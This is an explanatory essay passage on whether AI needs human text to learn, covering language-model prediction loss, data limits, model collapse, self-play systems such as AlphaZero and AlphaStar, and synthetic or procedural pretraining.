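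Bilokon's best reply is that a natural network could learn for itself. He cites equilibrium propagation, a method in which a network settles into a low-energy state, as many physical systems do. A gentle push moves the network's output towards the right answer, and each connection changes according to how its state differs before and after the push. This needs no separate machinery to send errors backwards, so it seems better suited to chemistry than ordinary backpropagation is, and might also suit analog chips. Something would still have to supply the right answers and benefit from the learning.

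In a looser sense, neural networks came before people. Bacteria use networks of proteins to process chemical signals and control which way they swim, and jellyfish have had nerve nets for more than 500 million years. These networks evolved through small changes that helped organisms survive, as Bilokon's argument requires. But a jellyfish can't pass its nerve connections to another jellyfish, and neither kind of network gave rise to a fast digital computer until humans learned to build one.

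## Learning from human writing

Engineers used computers to build networks that could learn quickly, and the networks learned mostly from human writing. Hinton describes this as a single step in which the new intelligence absorbs everything people ever wrote. But the networks are trained only to predict the next piece of a text, and it isn't obvious why that should produce more than a good mimic.

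### How prediction draws knowledge out of text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a passage, it gives every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, a probability of coming next. The loss measures how far off it was:

loss = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*,

where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% costs 1 bit, 25% costs 2 bits, and one in a thousand costs about 10. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, use the same quantity, which they call surprisal, to compare models with people, because people take longer to read words with high surprisal.

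Suppose the passage is "She dropped the ice cube into the hot tea, and a minute later it had", and the next word is "melted". A network early in training might give "frozen" a higher probability, because that word often appears near "ice". The network gives each word a score, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. The loss falls fastest when the right word's score rises in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is that word's probability, and every other word's score falls in proportion to its own probability. The table shows one large step of this kind, treating all the remaining words as a single option.

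| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| melted | 25% | +0.75 | 50% |
| frozen | 50% | −0.50 | 29% |
| vanished | 12.5% | −0.125 | 10% |
| anything else | 12.5% | −0.125 | 10% |

The loss falls from 2 bits to about 1. Real training can't change the scores directly, so backpropagation turns the desired changes into tiny adjustments to the weights. The same weights also affect predictions about butter in a pan or snow in spring, so a change that helps with one passage tends to help with others like it.

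The network can't memorise all of its training text. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculated that its 70-billion-weight version has room for about 0.07 bits per token. A token of English carries roughly 4 bits, so the weights could store less than 2% of the text. Training therefore favours compact rules that predict many passages at once. For example, a procedure for carrying digits takes much less space than a list of answers to all 810,000 additions of two three-digit numbers.

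Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a more ambitious example in 2023. At the end of a detective novel, the detective announces the culprit's name. A model can infer from grammar that a name comes next, and it can get a list of characters from the rest of the book. To do better than guess from that list, it has to follow the clues.

Some experiments have looked inside networks for this kind of understanding. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match.

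But training on prediction rewards an accurate model of the world only as far as it improves the predictions. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in New York. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and closing 1% of the real streets cut its accuracy to about two-thirds. Training on prediction also rewards a language model for predicting the mistakes that writers commonly make, so later stages of training have to teach it to give the true answer.

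### What the text contains

Much of what people know is too hard for any one person to discover. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, leave the solids for two days and then bake them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a clever newcomer would probably decide that the other steps were unnecessary. The damage from skipping them takes years to appear. The method survives because each generation copies it faithfully, mostly without knowing why it works.

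The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares the way human cultures build on earlier improvements to a ratchet. Faithful copying keeps an improvement from being lost, so the next generation can add to it. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but they show little sign of building up improvements this way. Writing strengthens the ratchet because a reader can learn from someone who died centuries ago.

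A language model learns from text what people have already discovered, so it doesn't have to repeat their searches. It can learn calculus without redoing the centuries of work on geometry that came before it, which partly explains why training takes so much less computation than rerunning evolution would. Text also records how people reached their results. Worked solutions, corrected code and arguments on internet forums give a model examples of reasoning, as well as facts, to predict.

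In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) say it is a mistake to treat large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. Shalizi (2025), a statistician and co-author of the paper, adds that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass between minds, and he calls language models "a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell, a political scientist, call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

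The psychologist Alison Gopnik has some experimental support for this view. In 2023, she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy reported asking children, adults and language models to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which goes with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base. Children and adults mostly chose the teapot. Most of the models chose it less often than the children did, which suggests the models relied more on which words go together than on what objects can do.

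One reply is that the source of a system's knowledge does not determine what the system can do with it. Mathematicians also learn from books, and nobody says they merely retrieve what they read. No search of existing text could have found the proof of Erdős's problem in May 2026, because nobody had written it. Farrell and colleagues could fairly answer that markets also produce things no participant knew, such as prices, but this makes "social technology" so broad that a social technology could also be intelligent. Their account fits a model that has only been pretrained better than one that developers have also trained to carry out long tasks. These points do not settle whether such a system has motives of its own.

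### What a newborn starts with

Babies also start with some inherited information, but surprisingly little. Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* puts one copy of the human genome at 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

To list the human brain's wiring, a genome would have to specify at least which neuron each synapse leads to. Picking out one of about 80 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so 100 trillion synapses would take about 460 terabytes, or 600,000 times the size of the human genome. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome could hold a table of all their possible connections about 2,000 times over.

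Rules for growth take up much less space than a list of connections, and Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability such rules can encode. They took a network with about 600,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits, and gave each of its neurons a label, loosely like the molecular tags on real neurons. A second network, with only about 2,000 weights, stood in for the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the two networks, so that the large one ended up with wiring that the small one could generate.

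| Digit-recognising network | Correct answers before further training |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10% |
| Weights from a "genome" 1,038 times smaller | 79% |
| Weights from a "genome" 322 times smaller | 94% |
| For comparison, after full training | about 98% |

So a short description can pass on a good deal of skill, though the skill didn't transfer to every task. A network with weights generated for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. But on more complex tasks, the compressed wiring helped with new problems. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent throughout, so the experiment shows what a small genome can encode but not how evolution would find it.

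Real animals also inherit specific skills. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, points out that a spider can hunt from birth and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a pup raised by another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, though he regards humans as an outlier because they spend so long learning.

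### Children and small language models

Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. Someone reading eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read them all.

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on 100 million or 10 million words. Its best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collected the results.

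| | BLiMP score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-2 design, 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual adults | about 90% |
| Adults' combined judgments | 96% |

GPT-BERT, which learns to predict both the next word and hidden words in the middle of a passage, won the 2024 competition. Charpentier and colleagues report that no new entry in the 100-million-word category matched it on the main language tasks in 2025. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) cites an interim leaderboard from 6 May 2026 on which the best English score in that year's new multilingual category was 80.75%.

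These models do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Children hear few examples of this kind but still learn the rule. Small models do barely better than chance on such questions, and going from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children learn the rule because they are born with knowledge specific to language. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute nor confirm this. But Wilcox (2025) thinks the challenge has shown that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not by humanlike means.

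Language models seem to learn rather differently from children. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, as models trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 rules of the BabyLM challenge also allowed ten passes over the training text, while a child hears most sentences once.

Small models also lack an ability that makes large ones useful, in-context learning, which means picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits it needs appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than a child hears. Large models may therefore use some of their enormous quantity of training text to develop the ability to learn quickly, which children inherit through evolution. Part of the remaining difference arises because a large model also learns dozens of languages, law, medicine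 and programming.

### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), where he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't learn to do this so quickly by twitching its muscles at random until something worked, so he thinks evolution must have given its brain a very good starting point. AI developers won't rerun evolution, but they can also give a network a starting point by training it to predict the vast number of documents on the internet.

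A learner that relies on rewards has to succeed occasionally, or it gets nothing to learn from. If a task takes 20 correct actions in a row, with 50 to choose from each time, choosing at random succeeds about once in 10<sup>34</sup> attempts. Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI, where he worked on a program meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but which almost never earned a reward. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which have already learned roughly what a login button does, and this works much better.

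Patel objected that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, since the genome is far too small to hold a brain's worth of weights. Karpathy partly agreed. He said that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds circuits for learning and solving problems. He suspects that the facts often hinder models, which rely on them when they should be reasoning. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

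Patel's objection seems right about people, but it is too strong for animals in general, since the foster-raised deer mice inherit something specific about burrows. The comparison works best as a claim about pretraining's role, because the two processes differ in most other ways.

| | Evolution | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Size of what it passes on | 775 megabytes for a human | 2 terabytes for a trillion 16-bit weights |
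| Measure of success | Surviving offspring | Prediction of human text |
| Main result | Rules for growing a brain, instincts and a capacity to learn | Knowledge and a capacity to learn |
| Needs earlier minds | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for the origin of digital intelligence, because pretraining can stand in for evolution only after evolution has produced creatures that write. Karpathy calls the resulting models "ghosts", imperfect copies of humanity's documents. Richard Sutton rejects imitation even as a starting point.

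### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world to produce human-level intelligence. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child's eyes have delivered

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes.

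A text collection of 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, holds about 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. So a small child has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large model gets from text. (In 2024 LeCun put the child's total ten times higher, because he assumed that each nerve fibre carries more.)

Raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, however. One second of a child's view is nearly the same as the next, while a page of text may summarise years of work. Children who are blind from birth get none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. LeCun replies that the repetition is useful, because a system can learn only from patterns it can predict. Blind children also have touch, sound and movement to learn from, so their example weakens his arithmetic more than his wider point. Writers leave out what every reader already knows, such as how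 hard to grip an egg, and people don't learn skills such as riding a bicycle from a manual.

LeCun wants to train networks on video instead. No one can predict where each leaf on a tree will be in a second's time, so his networks predict an abstract summary of the next scene rather than every pixel. In 2025, his colleagues at Meta trained one on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. He then left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris company that raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop the idea. *LeWorldModel*, a 2026 paper he co-wrote, describes a small version that learns from raw pixels on a single chip in a few hours.

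So far, text has taken machines further in reasoning than LeCun's argument would suggest. In 2019, Zador thought AI should aim for the intelligence of a mouse first, and that human reasoning might then be a fairly small step. Text instead let engineers make progress on reasoning without first building mouse-level intelligence. The remaining gaps are mostly in handling the physical world, as his argument and LeCun's would imply.

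### How much text is left

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and probably between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for differences in quality and for reusing text, since other researchers had found that training on the same text up to about four times helps almost as much as training on new text. Epoch expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

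Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate. If training sets grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from there, they would reach the limit in 2027. Companies often keep the size of their training sets secret, so it is hard to tell how close the leading companies are to the limit.

Using up the stock of text would probably slow progress from pretraining without ending it. Adding text already brings diminishing returns. In the scaling laws DeepMind researchers published in 2022, each doubling of the text removes only about a fifth of the loss caused by having too little. Developers can add images, video and private documents. They can also look for methods that learn more from each word. Children learn from far fewer words, which shows that there is a lot of room for improvement, even allowing for what they inherit.

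### Training on model output

Models can also produce training text, but this may make later models worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this decline "model collapse".

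When language models learn from text written by earlier models, rare words and facts disappear first. Suppose a word appears on average once in every thousand words, and a model writes 1,000 words for its successor to learn from. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 37%. If it never appears, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any of the models after that. In genetic drift, a small population loses rare gene variants by chance in the same way. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer facts, which can still be lost.

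Collapse depends on throwing the human text away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared two policies for a simple statistical model that fits a line to noisy data. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth has ten times the error of the first. If the output is added to everything that came before, each new batch makes up a smaller and smaller share of the data. The error can then never exceed

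1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π<sup>2</sup>/6 ≈ 1.64

times its original size. Small language models behaved in much the same way. Even in Shumailov's experiment, keeping 10% of the original text in each generation prevented most of the damage.

Keeping human text in the training data doesn't solve every problem. In 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed for simple models that if even one example in a thousand comes from a worse source, adding more of the same mixture eventually stops helping. Developers can avoid this by checking a model's output before training on it. A computer can run a program or verify a proof, and keeping only what passes gives the next model information that the last one didn't reliably have. Such checks are much harder to find for history or legal advice.

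Carefully chosen model output can be very good training material. A third of the training text for the winning BabyLM entry in 2024 came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages and stories written by a larger model. That model had trained on a vast amount of human text, so the winner indirectly learned from far more than its 100 million words.

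## Learning without human writing

Text written by a model still depends on people, because the model first learned from human writing. Other systems start with random weights and learn without human examples. In board games they have overtaken programs trained on human play, but in more complicated settings they have often done much worse. It is still unclear whether digital intelligence needs human writing or whether writing is only the quickest way to start.

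### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. It had started by copying moves from human games. The next year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. This program started with random weights and the rules of the game. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

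AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search tries out sequences of moves. It spends most of its time on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, and some on moves it has rarely tried. Training repeats four steps:

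1. Search from the current position, then play one of the moves that the search visited most.
2. Carry on until the game ends, and score it by the rules.
3. Use gradient descent to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimates closer to the final result.
4. Use the improved network to guide the next searches.

Suppose the search makes 1,600 visits, the number AlphaGo Zero used for each move, and there are three moves to choose from.

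| Move | Network's probability | Visits by the search | New target for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 300 | 19% |
| B | 30% | 1,200 | 75% |
| C | 10% | 100 | 6% |

The network ranked move A above move B, but looking ahead showed that B was better. After enough training, the network ranks B first before any search, so later searches can focus on what happens after B. The network also learns from the game's result. If it estimated +0.2 and the player won, which counts as +1, its squared error was (1 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64, and training reduces this error.

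The first games are random, but the rules still score them correctly. The network can therefore learn to judge positions near the end of a game, and the search uses those judgments to evaluate earlier positions.

### Self-play against human games

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

To see what human games would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training.

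That experiment compares self-play with imitation alone. AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether human games help as a starting point, because it used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but added human games and some hand-designed inputs. After 40 days of training and 29 million games, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Human games were evidently unnecessary, and they may have held AlphaGo Master back, though the two programs also differed in other ways.

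In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) matched AlphaZero against the leading program in each game.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

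AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to play games in parallel. During training, it discovered the twelve openings that people play most often. Some chess programmers objected that the match conditions put Stockfish at a disadvantage. In a 1,000-game rematch that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

### StarCraft

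Board games suit this method unusually well because both players see everything and a program that knows the rules can simulate future moves exactly. In the video game StarCraft II, by contrast, players build bases and armies in real time and can't see most of what their opponent is doing. A player has roughly 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It learned first from 971,000 recorded human games and then by playing against other versions of itself. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues also tested how much the human games mattered, using a shorter training run on a single map. On their scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, and a lead of 200 points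 means winning about three games in four.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |
| *For comparison: the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent* | *418* |

The self-taught version would win only about one game in six against an opponent meant for beginners. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with an example. A program that has learned to fight fairly well with ground troops loses more often when it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so it stops building them. To find out that aircraft can be better, it would have to carry out a long, precise series of actions by chance.

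The biggest gain came from imitating human play. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised the program's rating by only 84 points, but penalizing it for straying from human play during this later training raised the rating by another 380. Without the penalty, the program presumably forgot strategies it had copied but not yet learned to use well.

The experiment doesn't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn from scratch, because a longer run might have done better. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game, learned without human games and beat a team of professionals in 2019. But its designers simplified some of the rules and gave it hand-made rewards for intermediate achievements, and those rewards still contained human knowledge about how to play.

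### Finding diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft has no opponent to learn from and, in its usual form, no score. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone, make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground. In 2022, OpenAI trained a program on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The program could make diamond tools, but one that started from random weights and got the same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward.

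DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, found diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the result and reward of each action. It then practises on short sequences generated by this model, so it needs less time in the actual game. It found a diamond in every run within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second.

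The researchers made the Minecraft task easier. DreamerV3 earned a reward the first time it got each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, which guided it toward the items it needed. It could craft an item with a single command instead of dragging objects with a mouse, and blocks broke faster than usual. OpenAI's program used the ordinary mouse and keyboard, which partly explains why it needed help from human videos. Still, DreamerV3 shows that a machine can learn a long chain of skills from its own experience if someone rewards the steps.

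### "Zero" methods that start from human text

Two well-known language systems from 2025 have "Zero" in their names, but both began with models pretrained on human text.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The "zero" means that this reinforcement learning used no human examples of reasoning. The model wrote several answers to each maths or programming problem, and a program checked them. If 4 out of 16 answers were right, training made those 4 more likely and the other 12 less likely. R1-Zero learned to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its mistakes. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

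If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. A network with random weights would almost always get all 16 wrong, so R1-Zero depended on its pretraining to get some right.

Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, also uses no human-written problems. One model both sets programming puzzles and solves them. It might have to predict the output of a short program, or find an input that would produce a given output. A computer runs the program to check the answer. The reward for setting a puzzle is one minus the proportion of attempts that succeed, or zero if every attempt fails, which favours puzzles that are hard but possible. A puzzle that the model solves a quarter of the time earns a reward of 0.75.

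Absolute Zero raised the average score on maths and programming tests by 10.2 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights that had already trained on a lot of code. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-weight model of the same family and 13.2 for a 14-billion-weight one. The method worked better on models that were more capable to begin with, so it adds to what they learned from human text and doesn't show that a model could do without that text.

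A 2024 system by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues is closer to AlphaZero. It started with random weights and the axioms of a few areas of mathematics, made up its own conjectures and learned to prove some of them. It dealt only with elementary statements in a formal language.

### Pretraining on patterns instead of text

Other researchers keep pretraining but replace some or all of the text with computer-generated data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) argues that this can work, even though running a program cannot add information that its inputs lacked, because a learner needs structure more than information. A string of random letters contains as much information as possible but has no patterns to learn. Passing it through a randomly generated neural network produces output with less information but more patterns. Bloem found that a model trained only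 on such output could predict real data, including text and code, better than chance, and that larger models did better.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on grids of 144 cells instead of text. Each cell had one of ten states, and its next state depended on its current state, its neighbours' states and a little randomness. The researchers generated a different rule for each grid, so a model could predict what came next only by working out the rule from what it had already seen. After 164 million tokens of this, the models trained on ordinary text. The largest, with 3 billion weights, learned up to 1.6 times as fast as a model trained only on text.

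Its final perplexity was also about 6% lower. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. A 6% reduction lowers the loss by about 0.09 bits per token. The effect on reasoning tests varied. A smaller model's score on school maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, but its score on a mixed set of reasoning tasks rose by about ten points.

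In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues used even simpler material, such as balanced brackets and lists to sort. Practice with brackets raised a small model's accuracy at finding one item in a long list from 10% to 98%. When the researchers shuffled the practice sequences, the benefit disappeared, so it must have come from the order of the symbols. Larger models that started with a little of this practice (0.1% to 0.3% of the training data) reached the same loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the computer code or 86% of the maths that they would otherwise have needed.

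Lower loss doesn't always mean better language skills, though. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata or protein sequences, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best models reached the usual loss with about 40% fewer tokens, but their scores on tests of grammar and comprehension hardly changed. Extra English text helped far more than any substitute. Some substitutes also had human influence, since people wrote the music and the grammars came from a collection of English sentences.

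In contrast, Lee and colleagues found that training on data from cellular automata helped more than adding ten times as many tokens of web text. The most likely explanation is that their models later trained on billions of words anyway, so a bit more text taught them little. Veitsman and colleagues trained their models on far less text. If this explanation is right, artificial patterns are most useful to a model that already has plenty of human writing to learn from, and are a poor replacement for that writing.

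### Self-play with no data at all

 

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used no human language in training. They started two networks with random weights. The generator writes short programs in a programming language with only eight basic instructions, closely related to the one in which self-copying programs arose. The learner tries to predict what the programs print.

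The researchers rewarded programs when the weight changes that would help the learner better predict their output matched the direction in which its weights had recently been moving. A program gets little reward if the learner has already mastered it, or if its output is unlike anything the learner has managed to learn. Rewarding difficulty fails because a program that prints random symbols is as hard to predict as possible and teaches the learner nothing.

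Within 512 rounds, the generator produced Fibonacci numbers and quadratic and cubic sequences. Random programs would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce any of these. As computation increased, the learner steadily improved at predicting real text, images, music and speech, although it had trained on none of them. It also developed in-context learning, and could reverse a string almost perfectly after several examples in its prompt.

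Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by dividing what a model learns from data into two parts:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sub>c</sub><sup>β</sup> + *C*/*D*<sub>u</sub><sup>γ</sup>

*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and *N* is the size of the model. *D*<sub>u</sub> is the amount of universal structure the model has learned from, such as repetition and nesting, which occur in nearly all data. *D*<sub>c</sub> is the amount of contingent information, such as the French word for "dog" or the boiling point of water. The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase *D*<sub>u</sub> as long as there is computing power to run it, but it can't increase *D*<sub>c</sub>, because computation alone can't reveal which of many possible worlds is the real one.

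The experiment is small, with fewer than 25 million weights per model, and human data played a minor part, because the researchers used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Models trained on artificial grammars also predicted text and code better than the self-play models did. But the results suggest that some of what language models get from human writing is not specifically human, and that a machine could produce it for itself.

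### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton think the contingent part should come from the world. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that imitation can't take it beyond what people know. They want agents that learn over months or years, act in the world as well as in conversation, and get rewards from measurable results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.

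The essay allows for agents that start with human data. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence without human data. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. In June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. By September it was worth $5 billion and had hired six more "cofounders", several from Google DeepMind, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

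Sutton left Keen, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that language models are flawed because their weights stop changing once people start using them, so they can't keep learning from what happens. The world is far more complicated than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. No agent can learn everything in advance, so each has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

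Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth having. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data it needed. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. The self-play experiment partly addresses Javed's objection, because the generator selected the data itself. But its programs contained nothing about echoes or bats, so Sutton's objection remains.

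Sutton doesn't object to prior knowledge itself. He expects people to copy an experienced agent and let the copies keep learning, instead of training each new agent from scratch. But that still leaves the problem of how the first agent learns.

### Sparse rewards, slow experience and simulators

A learner that starts from nothing rarely succeeds, and it learns little from failures that it expected. If the chance of success is *p*, then finding out whether an attempt succeeded provides on average

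−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits of information.

| Chance of success | Information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| One in a million | 0.00002 bits |

Self-play keeps the chance of winning near 50%, because the opponent is always about as good as the player. AlphaZero also gets a target for every move from its search, so it learns much more than one bit from each game. Most tasks have neither advantage. Cooking and medicine, for example, have no equally matched opponent and no exact set of rules for looking ahead. Rewarding intermediate steps can help, as in Minecraft, but someone has to know what the steps are.

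Experience is also slow to collect. A person who played ten games of Go a day would need nearly 8,000 years to play the 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's longer run. AlphaStar's training lasted 44 days and ran 16,000 matches at once for each of twelve programs. A robot can't practise faster than real time, and it may break something while it explores. Many robots running digital copies of the same program could pool what they learn, but someone would have to build and maintain them all.

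Simulators avoid much of this problem if they are accurate enough. The rules of Go fit on a page, so a perfect simulator of Go is easy to write. A simulator of a kitchen has to include friction, heat and breaking eggs, and a program trained in it may learn to exploit its errors. Some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, but Javed replies that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they failed to match the road. He and Sutton would rather have agents learn their own simulators from experience, as DreamerV3 does on a small scale.

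Text avoids all three problems. Every word gives a model something to learn from, billions of words are available at once, and they describe the real world. This is why developers still train the leading AI models on text first, even though they now rely heavily on reinforcement learning afterwards.

### What people still supply

People were intelligent long before anyone could write, so intelligence in general doesn't require text. But those people had brains shaped by evolution, and they learned from one another by watching and talking. A machine that learned without human text would have to get the equivalent of both from somewhere else. The experiments differ in how much of this their designers provided.

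| System | Human examples | World to learn in | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | The rules of a board game | Winning |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 recorded games | StarCraft II | Winning, and following human strategies |
| DreamerV3 | None | A simplified Minecraft | Twelve items on the way to a diamond |
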